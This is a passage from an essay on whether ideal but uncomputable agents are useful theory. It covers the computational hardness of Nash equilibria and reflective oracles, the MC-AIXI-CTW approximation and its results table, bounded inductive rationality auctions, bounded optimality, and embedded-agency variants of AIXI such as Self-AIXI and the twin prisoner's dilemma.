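Economists use equilibrium to predict behaviour as well as to define stability. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou criticise its use for prediction: "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market." *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues that if the existence of equilibria matters to debates about free markets, the difficulty of finding them should matter too.

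Finding an approximate equilibrium can also require a lot of communication. Roughgarden presents a theorem by Yakov Babichenko and Rubinstein about two players who each know only their own payoffs. For a small enough margin, the number of bits they must exchange to find an approximate equilibrium can grow as some fixed power of the number of actions, even if both have unlimited computing power. So no learning process in which each player uses only their own payoffs and the history of play can reach an approximate equilibrium quickly in every game. Unlike the results about PPAD, this theorem needs no unproved assumption.

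Defenders can reply that an equilibrium still describes what stable behaviour would be, because under any other combination of strategies at least one player has a reason to change, even if no one can calculate where the changes will lead. That is correct, but play may never settle. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley found a game with three actions per player in which a simpler form of fictitious play never converges to an equilibrium. Milionis and his colleagues prove a much broader impossibility result for processes that meet a few minimal requirements, and conclude that Nash equilibrium is an incomplete description of how players may behave in the long run.

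Critics can also overstate what PPAD-completeness shows. It concerns the hardest games of each size, and a real market may not resemble them. Fast approximation methods exist, for example, for games where each player's payoff depends on how many others choose each action but not on who they are, as in some models of traffic. Roughgarden thinks multiple equilibria were already a serious problem for prediction, and observes that even a fast algorithm would not show that people behave as if they were running it. Hardness therefore removes a general reason to expect equilibrium in large games, but it does not invalidate the definition or rule out equilibrium in a particular market.

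### How far the precedent carries over

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who choose by querying a reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium. It follows, though they do not draw this conclusion, that computing such an oracle is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium.

An approximate oracle may give a wrong answer when the true probability is within 0.01 of the cut-off. Each player's comparison program makes the distance between this probability and the cut-off half the difference in expected reward between two actions. A player using this oracle can therefore choose the worse action only when the expected rewards differ by at most 0.02, so the players are in an approximate equilibrium. A program that quickly calculated the oracle's answer probabilities for the players' queries in any game would quickly find approximate equilibria.

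Daskalakis and his colleagues prove that this is PPAD-complete for games with many players who have two actions each and interact with at most three others, if the margin is small enough. The comparison programs for these games are short, since each has to simulate only a few other players. Rubinstein notes that the problem remains PPAD-complete for many-player games even at some fixed margin. Approximating a reflective oracle on these queries is therefore at least as hard as any problem in PPAD. Programs can approximate the solution as closely as one likes, as Wyeth and colleagues say of their own construction, but if PPAD is hard, no program can do so quickly in every case.

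This hardness affects even a tiny part of the oracle, with finitely many queries and only programs that halt. Exhaustive search could eventually answer these queries to any chosen accuracy, but the complete oracle is uncomputable.

Agents with an exact oracle would still need to communicate. Babichenko and Rubinstein's bound should also apply to Wyeth and colleagues' learners if those learners know the game and care almost only about the current round. In some games, the number of rounds they need would then grow at least as fast as a fixed power of the number of actions.

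Nash equilibrium supports the modest claim that a definition of an ideal agent can remain useful after people learn that nobody can compute the agent efficiently. But an equilibrium of a finite game has advantages that ideal agents lack. For example, a computer can quickly check a proposed two-player equilibrium by comparing each player's payoff with what that player would get from each available action, whereas no finite record of prices can show whether a market satisfies the logical induction criterion.

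Game theorists can also solve small cases exactly, as with Anna and Ben, and learn where Nash equilibrium predicts well and where it fails by comparing the solutions with what people do. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta examined 1,417 penalty kicks in professional football and reported in 2003 that players had about the same success whichever side they chose, as equilibrium requires. In a 1995 experiment, Rosemarie Nagel asked people to choose a number from 0 to 100, with a prize for the one closest to two-thirds of the average. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, but the average in the first round was about 37.

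Unlike Nash equilibrium, AIXI has no cases small enough to compute exactly. Even in a world with two levers, its mixture contains every program, so nobody can work out its choices and compare them with a real agent's. Researchers must first replace the mixture with something simpler, so the comparison tests the replacement rather than AIXI.

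## From an ideal agent to one that can run

In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. He was writing about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed automaton that beat strong players, and he concluded correctly that someone was hiding inside it. He reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but that they cannot choose a chess move because a position allows many moves and none of them is necessary.

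In *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, Yudkowsky (2021) uses Poe's mistake to defend studying programs that nobody can run. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfect chess by following every legal line of play to its end and working backwards. He estimated that there were about $10^{120}$ lines, so a machine that checked one per microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years for its first move. Poe had identified the real difficulty, the number of possible continuations, but had not seen that a machine could try them one after another. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

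Yudkowsky grants that progress over those 47 years required faster hardware and also new ideas, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. He claims that people who cannot say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power do not yet know what the problem is. One test is whether they could write the program. Suppose a theory defines the best chess move as the one with the greatest "ideal goodness". Until someone specifies how to compute goodness, nobody can write the program, even for an infinitely fast computer.

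A commenter on the dialogue, gjm, thinks the comparison with chess is too favourable to Solomonoff induction. Shannon's search is finite, and he also described a shallower search, with a rough way of scoring positions, that real machines could run. The Solomonoff mixture needs infinite computation, so a sceptic can still say that no possible machine could reason that way. gjm thinks that going from infinite to astronomical computation, and then from astronomical to realistic, may each take as much insight as finding the solution that assumes unlimited computation.

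Another commenter, John_Maxwell, points out that one can sort a list by trying every order until one is correct. Twenty cards have about $2.4\times10^{18}$ orders, but merge sort, which repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones, needs at most 69 comparisons. Trying every order shows what sorting is but does not suggest merging. In chess, however, cutting the ideal search short gives a decent program. A solution that assumes unlimited computation therefore specifies the task, but it suggests a practical method only for some problems.

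### A number to aim at

Shannon had already proved a more useful kind of existence theorem in 1948. Suppose a noisy line flips each bit with probability 0.11. If the sender repeats every bit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, the error rate falls to about 3 per cent, but the message takes three times as long. Pushing the error rate towards zero in this way requires ever more repetition. Shannon proved that a better code can make errors as rare as one likes at any speed below

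$$C = 1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

message bits per transmitted bit, where $p$ is the probability of a flip. For $p=0.11$ the limit is almost exactly one half. No code can be reliable at a higher speed.

His proof chooses a code at random. For example, each of the $2^{400}$ possible 400-bit messages could be given a random 1,000-bit block as its codeword. The line flips more than 140 bits in only about one block in a thousand, and fewer than $2^{585}$ strings lie within 140 flips of the block that arrives. Since there are $2^{1000}$ strings of 1,000 bits, the chance that a wrong codeword lies that close is below $2^{400+585-1000}=2^{-15}$, or about 1 in 33,000. The average random code is therefore reliable, so at least one reliable code exists. But nobody could store or search a list of $2^{400}$ codewords.

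Engineers could nevertheless compare every code they built with the limit. Practical codes fell well short of it until 1993, when Claude Berrou and his colleagues presented turbo codes, which came close. In 2009, Erdal Arıkan proved that his polar codes, which are fast to encode and decode, approach the limit as blocks get longer.

Few results about ideal agents supply such a number. Choosing a universal machine fixes AIXI's expected reward, but no one can calculate it. Solomonoff's bound on total error depends on the length of the shortest program for the source, which is also uncomputable, although any known program for the source gives an upper limit. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory of logical induction gives no upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can achieve and no useful estimates of how much computation it needs. An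 engineer with a new algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences therefore cannot tell how much better it could be. Regret bounds come closest to Shannon's theorem, but they apply only to restricted classes of environment.

### Replacing AIXI's mixture

The best-known attempt to build a working agent from AIXI is MC-AIXI-CTW, which Veness, Ng and colleagues describe in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009). They divide AIXI's formula into a learning part (the mixture of all programs) and a planning part (the alternating sums and maxima), and replace each with an approximation that a workstation can run.

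Their agent encodes its history as bits and predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees, each of which specifies how far back to look in which circumstances. One tree might use only the last bit if it was a 1, but the last two bits if it was a 0. For each context that a tree distinguishes, the agent counts the 0s and 1s that have followed. After $a$ 0s and $b$ 1s, it gives the next 1 a probability of

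$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}.$$

This is close to Laplace's rule of succession, but the agent applies it separately in each context. As in the Solomonoff mixture, simpler hypotheses get more weight. A tree whose shape takes $\Gamma$ bits to describe starts with weight $2^{-\Gamma}$.

There are 458,330 trees that look back at most five bits. Most of the experiments allowed 96 bits, for which the number of trees has more than $10^{28}$ digits. Context tree weighting, a data-compression method that Frans Willems and his colleagues published in 1995, averages over all of them exactly without listing them. For each context $n$ it stores a probability

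$$P_n=\tfrac12 K_n+\tfrac12 P_{n0}P_{n1},$$

where $K_n$ is the probability that the counting rule gives to all the bits seen in that context, and $P_{n0}$ and $P_{n1}$ are the stored values for the two contexts that look one bit further back. Half the weight goes to stopping at this context and half to looking further. Since a new bit affects only the contexts that match the current history, the program updates 97 values and leaves the rest alone.

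Laplace's rule fails on a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1. If the trees can use at most one previous bit, there are two trees, one that ignores that bit and one that uses it, and they start with equal weights. After an initial 0 and eight more alternating bits, the tree that uses the previous bit is 70 times as likely as the other. The mixture then gives the correct next bit a probability of about 89 per cent.

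### Planning by sampling

Tic-tac-toe has nine actions and 19,683 ways to fill the board with noughts, crosses and blanks, so following AIXI's planning formula nine cycles ahead would mean examining more than $10^{47}$ branches. Veness and colleagues replace this calculation with Monte Carlo tree search, which programmers had recently used with great success in Go.

The agent imagines one possible future at a time. It picks an action, draws a response at random from its context trees, picks another action, and so on up to a fixed horizon. It then uses the total reward to update its estimate for every action along the way. When it reaches a situation that it has not yet imagined, it finishes the run with random actions. In familiar situations it tries each action once, and after that picks the one with the highest value of

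$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T(h)}{T(ha)}}.$$

The first term is the average reward that followed action $a$ in situation $h$, divided by the horizon $m$ and the range of possible rewards $\beta-\alpha$. $T(h)$ is the number of visits to $h$, $T(ha)$ is the number of times the agent tried $a$ there, and $C$ sets how strongly it favours actions it has rarely tried. If $C$ is 1, and one action has a scaled average of 0.6 after 80 tries while the other has 0.5 after 20, the first scores 0.84 and the second 0.98, so the agent tries the second next. With enough simulations, the estimates converge to the values the full calculation would give for the same predictor.

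### What the agent learned

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small games and mazes whose rules it did not know. The agent first explored, often by acting at random. They then measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles without deliberate exploration. The table lists the resources it needed to play nearly optimally. The last column gives its score with a simpler planner in place of the tree search, one that samples futures without building a tree.

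| Task | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | Average reward | With the simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
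| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock, paper, scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The tree search matters most when a good plan has several steps. In extended tiger, the agent sits in front of two doors, one hiding gold and the other a tiger. It can hear where the tiger is only while seated, but it must stand up to open a door. In rock, paper, scissors, the opponent plays at random except that it repeats rock after winning with rock. The best plan is to play scissors, which loses to rock a third of the time, and to play paper after each loss. This earns an average of 0.25 per round.

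The agent did at least as well as two earlier general learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on all these tasks. It also played a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ possible states, in which it could see only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. But it learned slowly. Even in Kuhn poker, which uses a deck of three cards, it needed five million cycles to approach the best possible average of 1/18 against an opponent playing an equilibrium strategy.

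A shorter paper on the same agent, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), claims that AIXI's generality "can be largely preserved". That seems too strong. A single program learned all these tasks, but it could learn only patterns that show up in a limited number of recent bits. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect it to handle real images or sound.

MC-AIXI-CTW also lost AIXI's ability to explore without a separate drive to do so. An agent needs to plan far enough ahead to benefit from what it learns if it is to explore this way. MC-AIXI-CTW looked only 2 to 12 cycles ahead, so Veness and colleagues had to add random exploration.

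The agent's two main algorithms came from data compression and games, and AIXI supplied the plan for combining them. A weighted mixture of models makes the predictions, and a search over future actions uses them. This plan was real guidance, but people working on other problems had already done much of the work of making the agent fast.

Later researchers reused the two halves in different ways. In 2016, Marc Bellemare and colleagues used a descendant of context tree weighting to estimate how unfamiliar a video-game screen was, and rewarded a neural network for reaching unfamiliar ones. As a result, the network explored much more of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, but the agent no longer approximated AIXI. In 2022, Samuel Yang-Zhao, Tianyu Wang and Kee Siong Ng stayed closer to the original. They let the trees test logical statements about the agent's history instead of only its latest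 bits, and used the agent to control simulated epidemics.

### An auction among hypotheses

MC-AIXI-CTW keeps AIXI's definition of a good choice and approximates it. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) changes the definition so that a program can satisfy it exactly. A bounded rational inductive agent faces a series of decisions. In each round $t$ it chooses an option, estimates that option's reward as $e_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward $h_t$.

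The agent must meet two conditions. It must not overestimate its rewards in the long run, so the average of $e_t-r_t$ must not stay above any positive number. It must also have a reason for ignoring an attractive hypothesis. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation in some set of rounds $M$, and its record

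$$\sum_{t\in M,\;t\le T}(r_t-h_t)$$

must fall without limit over the rounds $T$ in which the agent rejects it.

An auction meets both conditions. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the lower of its promise and its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward. All hypotheses also receive a small allowance each round, so that one with a bad record eventually gets another chance.

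Suppose that in each round the agent can take a sure reward of 0.6 or bet on a different remote binary digit of π. The bet gives a reward of 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. One hypothesis always recommends the sure reward and promises 0.6, so it breaks even whenever it wins. Another recommends the bet and promises 0.9. If nobody can predict the digits, this second hypothesis loses about 0.4 on average each time it wins with a full bid, and it soon has too little wealth to outbid the first. Its allowance lets it win occasionally, but the share of rounds it wins tends to zero.

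Because the theory's guarantee holds only in the limit, two allowance rules can both satisfy it yet differ greatly in how long a hypothesis must wait before it can make a winning bid. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of paying the $i$th hypothesis $1/(ni^2)$ in round $n$. The total overestimate can never exceed the allowances paid out, which come to about 24 after a million rounds. But if the tenth hypothesis has to bid 0.6 to win, it must wait more than $10^{25}$ rounds to save that much. Paying $1/(\sqrt n\,i^2)$ instead cuts the wait to about 1,000 rounds, which is short enough to be useful, but raises the possible overestimate to about 3,300 over a million rounds, or 0.0033 per round.

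### What the auction costs and what it keeps

The auction can include every hypothesis that runs within a given time limit and needs only slightly more time than that limit, because it starts with a few hypotheses and gradually adds others. For example, if the hypotheses may take time proportional to $t^2$ in round $t$, the auction can run in time proportional to $t^2$ multiplied by a factor that grows as slowly as one likes.

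Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the extra factor is unavoidable. If the agent ran within the limit, so would a hypothesis that simulates the agent, recommends a different option and promises a reward of 1. Whenever the agent's estimate was below 1, this hypothesis would promise more, but the agent could never test it because the agent never takes the option the hypothesis recommends.

The auction takes far less computation than the 2016 market algorithm, because it only has to find the highest bid rather than a fixed point. It keeps the market's general design, in which a growing list of time-limited programs compete with limited budgets and gain influence by being right. Two important results also still hold. The agent learns to value a bet on unpredictable digits at its average reward. And if some option guarantees a certain reward in each round, and an efficient program can identify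 the option and the amount guaranteed, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average guarantee.

The agent can also handle choices that depend on a prediction of its own behaviour. Suppose option A always gives a reward of 0.5, and option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. A reasoner that knew every logical fact would know which option it was about to choose, and the other option would then look better. The agent avoids this problem because its auction uses only the rewards it actually receives. Choosing B always gives it 0, so it learns to choose A almost always.

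This agent gives up most of the theory of belief. It assigns values to its options but not probabilities to mathematical sentences. It also aims only at the current round's reward, and its guarantees hold only in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could restore the coherence of a logical inductor's prices. They also leave open whether the theory can help anyone build better real-world systems, so it has not yet passed the kind of test that MC-AIXI-CTW has.

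### Is a runnable agent an approximation of the ideal?

The blogger nostalgebraist objects that no bounded agent can follow the advice of theories like these. They start with a set of practical strategies and define the ideal as searching through all of them and following the best, but that search is usually not a practical strategy. Any averaging or preference for simplicity that a real agent can carry out is already part of some strategy in the set, so the ideal describes only the extra benefit of doing these things on an impossible scale. On this view, calling a strong chess player an approximation of "consult every possible player and weight their advice by past success" explains nothing about how the player chooses moves.

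One reply is that chess programs did come from cutting an ideal search short. Another is that a designer who starts from an ideal has a list of simplifying assumptions to check first when the system fails. nostalgebraist answers the first reply by pointing out that the same ideal has many descriptions, and some give much better approximations than others when cut short. For example, ten terms of the series $4(1-\tfrac13+\tfrac15-\cdots)$ give π as about 3.04, while ten terms of the series John Machin used in 1706 give it to 14 decimal places.

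This is right about the quality of approximations, but theorems about an ideal can still be useful. Veness and colleagues bound their predictor's errors by adapting Hutter's proof for the full mixture. The proof works for any weighted mixture that contains a good enough model, and the bound depends on that model's starting weight. In AIXI's mixture that weight depends on an uncomputable quantity, but for context trees it depends on the number of bits that describe the tree, which can be counted. The bound for context trees also has a term for learning the probabilities in each context. The agent runs a single practical strategy, as nostalgebraist says, but the proof works only if we treat that strategy as an average over many.

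### Must a powerful predictor be complicated?

Shane Legg raised a different objection in his 2006 paper *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* He proved that if a computable predictor can learn every sequence whose shortest program has at most $n$ bits, the predictor must be at least about $n$ bits long. The proof measures the length of Putnam's procedure for generating a sequence that contradicts a predictor. The procedure consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so a 1,000-bit predictor must fail on some sequence with a program only slightly longer than 1,000 bits. Legg also showed that, beyond some level of power, predictors exist but a given formal system cannot prove that they are that powerful. He concluded that no short, elegant algorithm could replace Solomonoff's theory.

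Defenders can reply that his condition ignores running time. Putnam's procedure runs the predictor at every step, so it takes longer than the predictor. If we require success only on patterns that a program can generate within some time limit, the argument no longer applies to a predictor that may exceed that limit. The auction of Oesterheld and colleagues is a simple algorithm of this kind for decisions. It provably covers every hypothesis within a time limit by running slightly over that limit. Legg's theorem therefore rules out a short computable replacement for the whole Solomonoff mixture, but not short algorithms that are universal over time-limited classes.

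### Do approximations agree with one another?

Solomonoff prediction is uncomputable and depends on an arbitrary prior. Its defenders reply that computable approximations exist and that different priors converge as data accumulate. Neth's dilemma is that defenders cannot rely on both replies, because computable approximations need not converge with one another.

Context trees give a simple example. On the sequence 00110011…, a mixture of trees that look back at most one bit keeps giving probabilities close to one half, because 0 and 1 are equally common after either bit. The last two bits always determine the next one, so a mixture of trees that look back at most two bits becomes nearly certain of each bit, and the two mixtures' predictions remain different however much data there is.

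A defender could let the trees grow as data arrive, so that both mixtures eventually learn this sequence and any other pattern that a finite tree can capture. But for any particular computable method, Putnam's procedure still gives a computable sequence that defeats it, and another method could include that sequence among its hypotheses. The better reply is to give up the claim to universal agreement. Two mixtures over the same class of models, with different positive weights, do converge when the source belongs to the class. The designer then has to justify the class, much as AIXI's designer has to justify a universal machine. Engineers already do this by testing predictors on data, so Neth's argument does little to weaken the case for approximations as tools. It does mean that defenders cannot claim the same objectivity for approximations as they do for the ideal.

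### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoided ideals of this kind altogether. Their 1995 paper *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* asks which program would do best on a particular machine. If $\mathcal L_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V(l,M,E)$ is the expected performance of program $l$ on that machine in environment $E$, a program is bounded optimal if it equals

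$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal L_M}V(l,M,E).$$

Suppose a letter reaches a sorting machine every 20 milliseconds, and the designer has three programs for reading postcodes. They take 1, 10 and 100 milliseconds and are right 80, 95 and 99 per cent of the time. The slowest is the most accurate, but most letters would go by before it finished, so the 10-millisecond program is the best of the three. On a computer five times as fast, the slowest program would take 20 milliseconds and become the best.

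This definition answers nostalgebraist's objection, because the ideal is itself one of the practical strategies. It also gives designers a number to aim at, the performance of the best program, although nobody may be able to calculate it. But it moves the hard problem from the agent to the designer, who has to find that program. A machine with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so a best one exists, but there are more than $10^{19{,}000{,}000}$ candidates. Bounded optimality is therefore an existence construction too, although the object it defines can run.

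Russell and Subramanian made the designer's task easier with an asymptotic version of bounded optimality, which accepts a program if running it on a machine faster by some constant factor would make it match the best program on the original machine. Such programs are easier to combine. For instance, an agent that does not know how long it has can run programs designed for 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds in turn. If time runs out just before the last one finishes, almost 15 seconds have passed and the agent has the answer from the 4-second program, so it loses less than a factor of four in time. If the constant is not stated, though, the program may need a much faster machine than readers realize.

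Oesterheld and colleagues see a trade-off between bounded optimality and their own approach. They can construct an agent for any list of efficient hypotheses, but it need only behave sensibly in the limit. A bounded-optimal program does as well as its machine allows from the first decision, but designing one is generally hard. They add that the designer may face the same paradoxes of self-reference as the agent choosing between A and B. If other players can predict which program the designer will choose, the value of each program depends on that prediction.

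## Later theories built on the constructions

A result is more likely to last if other theorists need it than if they only cite it. Several recent theories of agents depend on a full reflective oracle, though nobody can run one. Most of these theories try to fix the same fault in AIXI, which reasons about its world as if it were outside it.

### An agent outside its world

AIXI predicts what the environment will return for each action, but it has no hypotheses about how its own actions arise. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) repeat a common comparison of AIXI to a video game player, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating the player. A real machine is part of its world, so its surroundings can heat its processor, damage its memory or read its program.

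A cautious trader, for example, might offer goods worth 100 dollars for goods worth 1 dollar, but only to a machine whose program already commits it to pay. AIXI chooses actions but cannot choose its own code, so it cannot give that assurance. Someone could connect its output to its program memory, but after the first rewrite the machine might no longer be AIXI, in which case the theorems about AIXI would not apply to it.

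*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) discusses a game, invented by Nate Soares of MIRI, in which thinking has physical effects. A box holds ten prizes and releases one to any agent that asks. An agent can take all ten by cracking a code, but the computation heats the agent up, and the box destroys the prizes if its thermometer detects the heat. Soares argued that AIXI is not equipped for this game because it does not understand that it runs on hardware. Wyeth finds the example weak because a program that approximates AIXI and controls what its hardware computes would learn from experience how its computations affect the box.

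He prefers a case that Samuel Alexander suggested, a robot that cleans up after a nuclear accident. In some rooms, radiation flips bits and makes the robot misbehave. Suppose the robot earns 0.5 for waiting outside such a room, 1 for cleaning it and 0 for wandering in it, and radiation makes it wander on four visits out of five. If AIXI's records list the actions the robot really took, cleaning earns 1 every time it appears in them. AIXI plans its future actions instead of predicting them, so it expects to clean next time. It keeps going back in and earns 0.2 on average. An agent that predicted its own behaviour would learn that it usually wanders, and would stay outside.

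### Predicting actions along with percepts

The most direct fix is to let a Solomonoff mixture predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter use the name "joint AIXI" for the agent that plans with this mixture. Theorists usually assumed that this approach would fail, but when Wyeth announced *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that he could find no solid proof that it would.

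Joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than any hypothesis in its mixture, so the mixture may contain no hypothesis that generates the history the agent sees. In that case, the usual guarantee that a Bayesian agent learns to predict does not apply.

Wyeth and Hutter consider a world that returns each action, 0 or 1, as the reward. AIXI's ordinary mixture learns this rule whatever the agent does, but the joint mixture may not. For at least one uncomputable series of actions, the probability the joint mixture gives to the correct reward keeps dropping below some fixed level under 1, and the probability it gives to the whole series of rewards falls to zero.

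The missing probability goes to programs that produce no further output. The mixture might assign 60 per cent to the correct reward, almost nothing to the wrong one, and the remaining 40 per cent to the possibility that the history ends there. If the agent rules out such endings and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1, it becomes nearly certain of the correct reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a mixture rescaled this way learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance.

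Both theorems follow easily from a 2011 paper by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane. Neither shows how joint AIXI itself behaves, because an adversary would pick the harmful series of actions, and the agent may never produce it. So even for this simple variant, nobody has fully proved the usual complaint.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had gone much further in 2012. In their most extreme model, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem that arises because an agent is part of its world, but they doubt that one with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

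### Self-AIXI and its missing assumptions

In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues, including Hutter, proposed a variant that does not plan its whole future. Self-AIXI keeps two mixtures, $\xi$ over environments and $\zeta$ over the policies it might itself be following. After a history $h$ it takes the action

$$\arg\max_a Q_{\xi^\zeta}(h,a),$$

where $Q_{\xi^\zeta}(h,a)$ is the expected reward from taking action $a$ now and then behaving as $\zeta$ predicts. Each choice improves on the predicted policy by one step. As the self-model learns that the agent makes such improvements, it predicts that they will continue, and the agent comes to act as if it were planning further ahead.

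In the lever example, where the right lever has a 20 per cent chance of always paying, Self-AIXI's choice depends on its self-model. If it predicts with ten cycles left that it will go back to the left lever whatever it finds, trying the right lever has an expected reward of only 4.7, against 5 for staying with the left, so it stays. If it predicts that it will keep pulling the right lever if it pays, the expected reward of trying it is 5.6, the same as for AIXI.

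Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI under certain assumptions. One assumption is that the agent's mixture of policies includes its own policy, but they do not construct a class of policies for which this is true. This is a version of the grain of truth problem in which the agent must be able to predict itself rather than another player.

Wyeth and colleagues solve it with the class they built for games, which contains every policy that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. Self-AIXI's policy belongs to this class because such a program can generate the mixture of these policies and compare the values of actions, which is all Self-AIXI has to do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* independently reports the same use of reflective oracles.

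Another assumption is that the agent has reasonable beliefs about situations it never enters. Wyeth objects that this requirement is obscure and essentially assumes the conclusion. He gives an example from a researcher known as Diffractor, in which an agent wants to cross from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. The best plan is to jump in and swim, but if the agent does not trust itself to swim, it stays on the island and never finds out that it would have swum. A reflective oracle puts the right policy among the agent's hypotheses, but it does not make the agent believe that hypothesis.

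### Wyeth's embedded agent

Wyeth's own proposal, self-reflective AIXI, uses a single mixture for both actions and percepts, as joint AIXI does, but gives its hypotheses access to a reflective oracle. It plans one step ahead. A program with the oracle can generate the agent's behaviour, so the mixture includes that behaviour, and the agent's predictions converge to the truth along the path it follows.

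This agent can learn that radiation corrupts its actions if a program with access to the oracle can describe how. If the corruption also gives every action some fixed minimum chance of occurring, the agent's choices become nearly optimal in the limit, because the accidents make it explore.

Wyeth also found that with a reflective oracle, using one joint mixture instead of Self-AIXI's two separate ones makes little difference. Each approach gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it. He regards the choice as an inductive bias, meaning a difference in starting assumptions that evidence can outweigh. But the two approaches can permanently disagree about what would follow an action the agent never takes.

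The same gap breaks Wyeth's main theorem. He tried to prove that an agent almost certain of its environment and its own policy must be nearly optimal. He has since marked the theorem as broken and does not think it is true as stated, because the agent may undervalue actions it does not take. For example, the swimmer may be almost certain, correctly, that it will stay on its island, but assign all its remaining probability to a world where it jumps in and sinks.

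There may be no fully satisfactory solution. An agent that plans its whole future would jump because it assumes it will swim. But the robot would go back into the radioactive room if it had the same confidence in its future actions.

### Universes that include the agent

Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and eleven colleagues at Google approached these questions from machine learning. When several agents learn at the same time, each one's environment keeps changing, so repeating what worked before can fail. Each agent has to predict how the others will change while they are predicting it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives each agent beliefs about whole universes. A universe is a probability distribution that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts, including whatever it sees of the other agents. The agent updates its beliefs on its own actions as well as its percepts,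 so an action can be evidence about what others are doing even if it has no effect on them.

They apply this to the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. The agent's rewards are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

If the other player's choice is unrelated to the agent's, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating. If the other player is a copy, it makes the same choice, so cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. By this reasoning, an agent that is unsure which is true should cooperate if it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy.

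Suppose two copies play repeatedly without knowing that they are copies, and each cares only about the current round. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that each gives at the start to facing a copy. So far both have always defected. A copy was certain to match the agent's moves, but an unrelated player would have done so only with some probability $m$. The probability of facing a copy is now

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)m}.$$

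With $\alpha$ at 10 per cent, the agents defect at first. Once $m$ has fallen to 10 per cent, the probability of a copy is about 53 per cent, and both agents switch to cooperation in the same round and keep cooperating. But $m$ can't fall below the probability that an unrelated player defects forever. If that is 20 per cent, the probability of a copy never reaches 50 per cent, and the agents defect forever.

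The Google team argues that a preference for simple hypotheses favours a large $\alpha$, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents. This argument seems incomplete because it doesn't account for the number of possible different partners. Suppose a policy takes 100 bits to describe, and stating that the other player is a copy takes 10 more. A universe with two copies then takes 110 bits, and a universe with any particular pair of different policies takes 200. But there may be nearly $2^{100}$ different partners, and together they could have about 1,000 times the weight of the copy. Then $\alpha$ would be about 0.1 per cent, and since "always defect" is a very simple policy, the agents would probably never cooperate. They might cooperate if stating that the other player is a copy took only one or two bits, so the outcome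 again depends on the choice of universal machine.

The argument is stronger for prediction. The team uses a version of Solomonoff's bound that limits the total prediction loss to the number of bits in the universe's weight. For the two copies, this bound is 110 bits if the agent's beliefs allow for the link between them, compared with about 200 if it learns about itself and the other player separately. The team warns that such bounds may be loose, and that the two sets of beliefs sometimes give the same predictions. But the linked beliefs never predict worse when averaged over the agent's own prior.

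### Embedded equilibria

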